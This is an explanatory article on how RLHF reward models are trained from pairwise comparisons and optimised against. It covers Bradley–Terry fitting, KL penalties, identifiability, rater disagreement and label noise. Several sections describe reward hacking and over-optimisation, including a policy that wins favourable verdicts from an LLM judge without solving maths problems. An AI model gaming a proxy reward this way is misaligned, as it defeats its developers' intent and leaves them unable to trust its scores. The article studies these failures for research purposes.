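# Reward models as proxies for human preferences: noise, over-optimisation, regularisation and ensembles

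## How a reward model is trained from comparisons and then optimised

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is intended to be higher the more people would like the response. Developers train the network on preference data, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred, then adjust a language model so that its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early version, from 2017, taught agents to play Atari games from human judgements of short stretches of play. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT made the method famous in 2022.

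*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on RLHF, describes the method as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify. A program can check a sum, for example, but nobody has a formula for a tactful answer to a worried user. RLHF instead trains the language model to increase a score, which is only a network's estimate based on a limited number of human choices. This raises the question of how far anyone can trust the score once a language model is optimised against it.

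### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that already answers questions, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The model is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y to any prompt x. The policy before any optimisation against the reward model is the *base policy*, written π₀.

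The developers draw two responses to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better, rather than asking for a model answer or a mark out of ten. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that politeness or tone has no single correct version to imitate. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, and the training label records only that preference. The rater may have cared about the right name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check, and the reward model has to learn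 which mattered from thousands of other comparisons.

Lambert reports that InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts and that raters ranked four to nine responses to each, so a prompt with nine responses yielded 36 pairs.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer that outputs a single number. If φ(x, y) is the network's internal representation of the prompt x and response y (a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B), the score is a weighted sum of its entries, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). Training adjusts the weights η and usually the rest of the network too.

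Something has to connect these scores to the raters' choices, and that is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that the Ramaphosa answer wins 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would imply 95%, and equal scores would imply 50%.

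Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a pair in which the rater preferred y_w and rejected y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over the dataset. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the Ramaphosa answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. Each training step pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice: 0.27 in the expected case, 0.73 in the surprising one. So the comparisons that pull hardest are those the model failed to predict, and they include the ones where the rater simply slipped. Most developers go through the data only once, Lambert notes, because further passes tend to overfit.

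### Two ways of optimising against the score

Whatever method they use next, developers want to know how far it has moved the policy from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The KL divergence between the optimised policy and the base policy is zero when the two are identical, and grows as the optimised policy favours responses that the base policy seldom gave. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of one nat means that a typical response from the optimised policy is about e, or 2.7, times as probable as it was under the base policy.

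The simpler method is best-of-n. The system draws n responses from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. No weights change, though every answer now costs n generations. The standard formula for the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 16 gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. The formula has a short derivation. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. For an ordinary draw u is uniform, while for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u), and the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n. Growth is slow: Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

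Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, so the true divergence is just under log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The bound is close to exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which should usually be the case for long free-form answers but often isn't for one-word answers.

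Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy's weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so, over many rounds. (Proximal Policy Optimization, PPO, is the classic algorithm, and Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, a popular later one.) Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift, so that the policy maximises

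(average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient λ sets the price of moving away from the base policy. This problem has an exact solution:

π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π_λ into the objective, which then becomes λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_λ.

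The optimal policy multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by exp(reward/λ). Suppose the base policy gave each of the two answers about South Africa, which scored 1.2 and 0.2, a probability of one half. With λ = 1, the optimal policy would return the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it would do so 98% of the time, because the ratio between the two probabilities grows from e to e⁴, about 55. Real training only approximates this optimum. The exponential applies to the whole score, including any errors. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, then at λ = 0.25 that response becomes about 55 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored ones.

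### What the score stands in for

The *true reward* is what the designers want maximised, but nobody observes it directly. The policy is instead optimised against a score called the *proxy reward*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses "proxy" broadly, to include trained reward models, rules that check a final answer, and language models prompted to act as judges.

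The true reward cannot be observed, so it is hard to measure how wrong the proxy is. Researchers could collect human ratings at every stage of optimisation, but Gao and colleagues judged this too expensive, since the effects are small and tracing a curve takes many measurements. They instead replaced the human raters with a large *gold reward model*, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score at every stage, which required little more than running the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell as optimisation continued.

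This setup makes measurement more precise but less realistic. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the preferred one, so the proxies learned from labels far more consistent than any group of human raters would give. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share blind spots that would not show up in the gap between their scores.

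Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied this method to creative writing with a gold evaluator of 32 billion parameters. They trained the evaluator on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, taking the story with more votes as the preferred one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They present their results as relative to this evaluator, not as findings about human judgements of quality. The same caution applies to all work of this type. A falling gold score proves that the policy has exploited a difference between two networks. It is usually plausible to infer that people would also like the responses less, but the score does not prove it.

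Regularisation is meant to limit the damage from a faulty proxy, and it can apply to either the reward model or the policy. Regularising the reward model restrains what it learns from the preference data, which changes the scores themselves. Combining several reward models into an ensemble also changes the scores. Regularising the policy leaves the scores as they are and restrains how far the policy is optimised against them. The KL penalty does this by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Raters usually compare responses from the base policy or something near it, so the reward model has had some training on the kinds of responses that a nearby policy produces. Ackermann and colleagues object that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and they note that some recent teams have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They instead penalise the size of the policy's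 gradient, which still regularises the policy but doesn't tie it to its starting point.

### Learned reward models in current training

In 2022 the training recipe centred on a learned reward model. By 2026 it also included reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards. Lambert describes RLHF as the part of this longer process concerned with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes more than 10,000 software-engineering environments in which test cases can check whether the model's code works.

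Developers still need a learned judgement where no test exists, but many have changed its form. A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning, whereas a Bradley–Terry model outputs only a number. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a generative reward model on human preference data. The stated reasons are that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and reduce the risk of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns proxy reward in ways the designers would not endorse. The later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) retains RLHF for chat quality, with newly collected preference data and a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify,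 the policy itself acts as the judge, using written rubrics and only a small set of human annotations.

On this evidence, scalar scores are still useful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, while generative models improved much more when scaled to 32 billion. Lambert thinks generative models still tend to score lower than scalar ones on the benchmarks built for reward models.

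A judge that writes its verdict is also an imperfect proxy. Ackermann and colleagues trained a language model of half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using a model three times its size as the judge. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the policy found ways to get favourable verdicts without solving the problems, and the true reward collapsed.

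## What comparisons can and cannot determine about a reward function

Even if developers had unlimited comparisons, and so knew exactly how often people choose any response over any other, they could not determine the reward function. Many reward functions predict the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and comparisons only partly identify a reward function.

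Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the reward functions that fit a kind of data equally well with those that serve a given purpose equally well. Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy, and harmful otherwise.

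### Constants and scale

The Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, so adding any number c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x doesn't change its predictions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If the Ramaphosa answer scored 101.2 and the Zuma answer 100.2, the model would still predict a 73% chance that the Ramaphosa answer is preferred.

The constant c(x) does not harm optimisation. Best-of-n returns the same response with or without it. Under a KL penalty, the factor exp(c(x)/λ) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt equally and cancels against Z(x). The constant does cause problems if someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below 2. A penalty during training can fix the value of the constant.

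It also causes trouble when the policy controls how long a task lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which each step costs the agent one point until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step doesn't change any comparison between equally long stretches of play, but the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. A reward model that scores a whole response once avoids this problem, though one that scored each step of an agent's work might not.

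The scale of the reward is ambiguous in a different way, because comparisons cannot separate it from how consistently raters choose. Suppose raters choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(β(r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂))), where r\* is the true reward and β measures their consistency. The Bradley–Terry formula has no β, so training recovers the product β·r\*. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 2, raters with β = 1 choose the better one 88% of the time, and the fitted gap is 2. Raters with the same values but β = 0.5 choose it 73% of the time, and the fitted gap is 1.

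Halving every score doesn't change their order, so best-of-n is again unaffected. But the policy trained with a KL penalty depends on r/λ, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling λ. A developer who tunes λ by trial and error will correct for this without noticing.

Comparisons show how large the difference in reward between two responses is only because raters are inconsistent. Skalse and colleagues show that choices with Bradley–Terry noise carry information about magnitudes, while perfectly consistent choices give only the order of the responses. If raters always pick the better response, the loss keeps falling as the fitted difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it.

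So far β has been the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines what happens when β varies because some differences take more effort to notice than others. In its example, responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of parameters, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but no three scores reproduce these win rates. The first and last win rates imply gaps of 0.4 from A to B and 2.0 from B to C, so the gap from A to C should be 2.4, but the win rate for A over C implies a gap of only 0.4.

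The fitted scores cannot match every choice probability exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are those whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. Best-of-n would then return B even when A was available, and more labels of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in this mistake.

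Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that the equivalent of β varied sixfold among them. Response times helped to separate close calls from easy ones. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were exactly tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release these timings, since a 50–50 split could mean either that two responses are equally good or that raters missed the difference. However, judging essays is very different from judging angles, so the sixfold figure may not apply to it.

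Absolute judgements are another way to supply the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response both a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. Comparisons alone cannot determine these, since multiplying every r and every s by the same number changes no prediction. Learning the probability that each response's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds solves this problem. Suppose a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold at 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding one at 1. The 50% chance means that r is 1. The 84% chance means that 0 is one standard deviation below r, so s is also 1.

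### From choices to values

The inferred reward also depends on what the developers assume raters are judging. This is clearest in tasks with many steps, where a rater watches two short clips of behaviour. Researchers have usually assumed that people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people favour the one with less *regret*, meaning the amount by which the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible. Where actions have predictable results,

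regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)),

and V\*(s) is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state s.

One of their illustrations compares a car speeding towards a wall with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. If a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1, the first clip's rewards sum to 0, because it ends before the impact, and the escape's sum to −1. A rater who judged by summed reward would therefore choose the first clip. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, because the driver went from a safe position to a doomed one. The escape has a regret of −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best outcome still available. Most people would presumably choose the escape.

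Knox and colleagues proved that, given unlimited regret-based preferences over all pairs of clips, any reward function that fits them has the same optimal policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show the best actions in each state. Preferences based on summed reward do not guarantee this. Knox and colleagues' counterexample is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins some prize or loses 10 with equal probability. Perfectly consistent raters who judge by summed reward will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Asking raters to choose between the gamble and the safe action would show whether it does.

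They then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a simulated delivery van. The regret model predicted held-out choices better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. With plenty of data, both models led to near-optimal driving, so the regret model's main advantage was that it needed fewer labels. The theorem also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is a strong assumption for hard tasks.

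The two models make the same prediction when a rater compares two complete answers to a prompt, because both answers start from that prompt and nothing follows either of them. The difference between the models matters when a response is one turn of a longer conversation, or one step in an agent's work, because the rater may also be judging what the response leads to.

Summed reward and regret are both guesses about how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without any such guess. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour. One such planner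 ignores the reward function and always does what the person did. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual answer to this sort of problem, favouring the simplest explanation, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that the person has no goals and mechanically follows a script. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they did. If (p, R) is the sensible explanation, it also takes about as long to describe a person who wants the opposite of R and is wrong about everything in the opposite way.

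Part of this argument is the conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. The evidence for this is that the sensible explanation must contain many facts about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than for wine. But any program that reproduces human behaviour has to reproduce those effects too, and the shortest one may well work through something like real goals and biases. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could "explain" the universe with a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because it is nearly the same length as the sensible one, however long that is.

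Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation cannot supply. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two weak assumptions of this kind on simulated agents in grid worlds. One was that the agent is close to optimal, and the other was that the observer knows its true reward in some of the tasks. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the errors from approximating the planner with a neural network outweighed this gain. Biases can even help an observer who knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent steers away from a hole whatever it wants, while an over-optimistic one risks falling in to reach the larger reward, which reveals where that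 reward is.

Reward-model training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the normative assumption that people choose the better response more often. This rules out the reversed explanation, that raters tend to choose the worse response, but not a bias that all the raters share. Suppose every rater gives some extra weight b(y) to a familiar format. Xing shows that the fitted reward is then β·r\* + b, which fits the comparisons perfectly, so the data would not reveal the bias. The policy will use the familiar format more, even where that lowers quality. To measure b, developers need prompts for which they already know the better answer.

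### Raters who do not share one reward

Preference data usually come from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from that input. They proved that when every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others.

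Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so it wins every majority vote. A's win rates add up to 1.2, B's to 1.4 (40% against A and 100% against C) and C's to 0.4. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives B a score of about 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. It predicts that raters will choose A over B 42% of the time, although they do so 60% of the time.

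Training stops when each response's predicted win rates have the same total as its actual win rates, because otherwise changing its score would reduce the loss. The predicted total rises with the score, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by their total actual win rate.

Many people would call B a good compromise, because no rater puts it last, while 40% put A last. More worryingly, if C were not in the data, A would get the higher score, since it beats B by 60 to 40. The ranking of the two best answers thus depends on which poor answers the base policy happened to produce alongside them.

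Designers might prefer to maximise average benefit, which depends on how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information mildly annoys the majority and matters a great deal to the rest, but each comparison counts the same, so the assistant learns to leave it out. They proved that Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average benefit if disagreement is distributed in the same way for every response. In general, though, no method can recover even this order from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings could, if everyone used the scale in the same way.

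The researchers also tested a real mixture of objectives, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters had labelled half the data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not indicate which objective applied. The researchers then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. The 25% fell to 13% when the researchers predicted a distribution of scores for each response and judged the response by the bottom 1% of that distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Judging responses this way treats disagreement as a reason for caution, which suits jailbreaks but would do little for the students who need grants.

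If developers can record the hidden context, they can give it to the reward model as an input. Otherwise, longer rankings help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise choices. For example, if half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair has a 50% win rate. The same is true if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. A few complete rankings would be enough to distinguish the two populations. InstructGPT's raters did produce such rankings, but splitting them into pairs and pooling the pairs discards this information.

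Real votes depart slightly from any single set of scores. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Chance alone would produce inconsistencies as large as those in the votes less than 1% of the time. But the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss was sampling noise. The votes mix many people and prompts, so we cannot tell from them whether differing values or uneven attention caused the misfit.

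### Responses that nobody compared

All these results concern responses that appear in the comparisons. When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, Pukdee and colleagues guarantee that training recovers the true choice probabilities for pairs that the data-collection process can produce, but not for other pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between responses linked by similar training comparisons. If raters compared short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, each group's scores would include a separate arbitrary constant. These constants would determine whether a short or a long answer scores higher, whereas a constant added to every answer to a prompt would not change their ranking.

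In practice, almost every response that a policy produces is new, and the reward model scores it by its resemblance to responses that raters compared. Suppose a reward model has two features, r = η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂, where φ₁ measures accuracy and φ₂ counts invented citations. If no response in the data has an invented citation, φ₂ is always zero, so the comparisons provide no information about η₂, and it keeps the value it had before training. If that value is 0.3, a response with ten invented citations gains 3 points, and the model predicts that people would choose it 95% of the time over an otherwise identical response with none.

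Real networks start from a pretrained language model, so their scores for unfamiliar responses are much better than arbitrary, but the comparisons still don't determine them. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about a reward learned in one environment and used in another where the agent can reach very different states. They say the scores there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies, and no guarantee is possible. The harm grows as optimisation moves the policy away from the responses that raters saw. Comparisons that included invented citations would determine η₂, but developers may not think to collect them until an optimised policy starts producing such citations.

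## Noise and disagreement in preference labels

Recorded preferences between two responses are often unreliable. Raters shown the same pair frequently disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. Researchers tend to call all of this noise, but it has several causes that need different remedies.

Sometimes a rater clicks the wrong button or loses concentration. These slips have little to do with the particular pair of responses, and asking again usually corrects them. Raters also misjudge hard pairs, such as two long proofs that each contain a subtle gap. Extra raters help less here, because they may all miss the same gap. Raters can also report their preferences accurately and still disagree, because they sometimes want different things.

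Strictly speaking, label noise includes only slips and misjudgements, where the recorded label differs from the preference it was meant to capture. But most datasets record only which response won, so these errors can't be distinguished from honest disagreement between annotators.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a nearly even split of labels on close pairs, so it can account for many rater errors there. It has no separate term for cases where a rater accidentally picks a much worse response.

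### How often raters agree

In the early RLHF studies, two raters typically agreed on about 60–75% of pairs. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement of nearly 80% among its own raters on a sample of 300 prompts. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. If each rater independently gives the right answer with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 60% therefore implies that each rater is right about 72% of the time, and agreement of 75% implies about 85%.

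However, an agreement rate of 75% would also result if raters were unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half. Researchers can learn more by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

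Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, which suggests that hard pairs caused much of the inconsistency. A 20% slip rate on every judgement would also produce the overall figure of 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but it would make strong and slight preferences equally stable. The study had only ten people, so this is weak evidence. Still, 68% is within the range of agreement that the early studies found between *different* people. The tasks differed, but it seems likely that raters would often disagree even if they all had the same values.

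Some apparent disagreement comes from ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas and could call them equal. They gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and preferred opposite ideas in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other didn't. Without a tie option, many of the tie verdicts would have been nearly random choices.

Raters also make errors because they can't check what they are reading. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a family of reward models, compares several labelling methods against labels that people had verified. Raters without language-model tools matched 76–81% of the verified labels, and a language model alone matched 63–75%. A combination of human guidance, a language model and retrieved examples matched 84–93%.

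Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the inconsistency. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3, the most consistent judge it tested on a benchmark of open-ended conversations, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. In *TaP*, by contrast, different language models agreed on more than 90% of pairs, though a bias shared by the models could also produce such high agreement.

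### What a few labels per pair can show

Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to separate these causes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looked for datasets with at least two judgements of each response. One dataset it used had three to five raters per pair, but another had only one for most pairs.

Suppose 60% of all potential raters prefer response A to response B. A single label will favour B 40% of the time. The majority of three labels will favour B when all three raters choose it or exactly two do, which has a probability of

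0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

So if the developers paid for three labels per comparison instead of one, they would still record the less popular answer 35% of the time. With five labels, this would fall to 32%.

Estimating the 60% itself is even harder. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p, estimated from n labels, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A margin of ten percentage points requires about 96 labels if the split is even and 92 if it is 60–40. With three labels and a 60–40 split, the margin is 55 points, which is too wide to be useful.

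A reward model can cope with noisy preference labels because it learns from thousands of similar pairs, and random errors tend to cancel out across them. The noise is a more serious problem for anyone trying to identify which individual labels in a dataset are wrong.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that may be wrong.

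| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 47.77% |

Cleanlab flagged nearly half of SHP's labels, which shows mainly that the classifier could hardly predict them, not that they are wrong. Cleanlab flags a label when the classifier's prediction contradicts it, so the share flagged depends on how predictable the labels are. If raters split 60–40 on some type of pair, even a perfect classifier will disagree with 40% of the labels, although every rater may have answered honestly. If the labels were coin tosses, the classifier would disagree with about half of them.

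The format of the data may have inflated the figures too. Pan and colleagues' method scores one response at a time, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons in that dataset. If they labelled every winner as good and every loser as bad, a poor answer that beat a worse one would be labelled good, and an accurate classifier would flag that label as an error.

A low share doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either. If a language model does the labelling and always favours longer answers, its labels are easier to predict, so Cleanlab would flag few of them even when they are wrong.

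### How random flips compress the scores

The simplest model of noise assumes that something reverses each label with a fixed probability ε, whatever the pair. Let P be the probability that the rater really prefers y₁. The record shows y₁ if the rater preferred it and the label survived, or if the rater preferred y₂ and the label flipped. The recorded share is therefore

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

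When a quarter of labels flip, the expected share of labels favouring y₁ is 0.25 + 0.5P, where P is the probability that a person prefers y₁. Even if everyone prefers y₁, this share is only 75%. A Bradley–Terry model that matches it sets the difference in reward to log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10, which is the largest difference any pair can have. In general, the maximum is log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the fraction of labels that flip. This is 2.20 for 10% noise and 0.41 for 40% noise.

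| True difference in reward | Share who prefer the better response | Recorded share with 25% flips | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 1.08 |

The better response still gets the higher score as long as ε is below one half, but the fitted scores barely distinguish a bad response from a terrible one. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give a good answer or one that is 5 points worse. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, the optimal policy would give the worse answer 0.7% of the time under the true reward and 25% of the time under the fitted reward. Developers could lower λ to compensate, but this would also magnify the other errors in the scores.

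The ceiling holds only if the network fits the overall shares. A large network trained for many passes can memorise individual labels, including the flipped ones, and score the worse response in a flipped pair much higher than the better one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels reduced the trained policy's win rate by 30%.

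### Changing the loss

The oldest remedy is *label smoothing*. Write L(w, l) for the ordinary loss when the preferred response is y_w, and L(l, w) for the loss if the label were reversed. Smoothing trains on a mixture of the two:

(1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w).

With ε = 0.1, the loss on a single label is smallest when the model gives it a probability of 90%, so training doesn't push the network to be more confident than that. This discourages memorising, but it compresses the scores further. When 25% of labels are flipped and ε = 0.25, the fitted share becomes 0.375 + 0.25P, and the largest possible difference in reward falls from 1.10 to 0.51.

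Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replaced the plus sign with a minus sign and rescaled the result:

[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss on the correct label. If the correct label is (w, l), the data contain it with probability 1 − ε and its reverse with probability ε. When we average over the two cases, the L(l, w) terms cancel and L(w, l) has a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.

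In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the loss was 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the flipped one. For ε = 0.25, the new loss is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite label. That gives −0.19 if the recorded label is correct and 1.81 if it has flipped. The average, weighted three to one, is 0.31, the same as the original loss with the correct label.

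Chowdhury and colleagues designed the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, but the loss also works for reward models. In their experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF, it performed better under heavy noise than the ordinary loss or smoothing. Their bound on the policy's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the noise rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. At 25% noise, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 2, so developers need four times as much data for the same guarantee as they would with noise-free labels. At 40% noise, they need 25 times as much.

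The negative term also increases the risk that a network able to memorise its training data will do so. When a pair has only one label, the loss falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in that label.

Smoothing and the debiased loss both assume that one flip rate applies to every pair and that developers know it. Chowdhury and colleagues tune this rate by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues instead predict a separate rate for each pair from the length of the responses, the probability the language model assigns to the text, and the difference between the rewards the model currently gives the two responses. They then train the model to predict the recorded label, which may have been flipped.

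Xu and colleagues' method reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Under the ordinary loss, a label with a 10% probability produces a gradient of magnitude 0.9 on each score. If the method estimates a 25% chance that the label was flipped, the magnitude falls to 0.15, and at a 50% chance it is zero. This helps when the label is wrong, but when the model is wrong, it makes it harder for the model to learn from the comparisons that could correct it.

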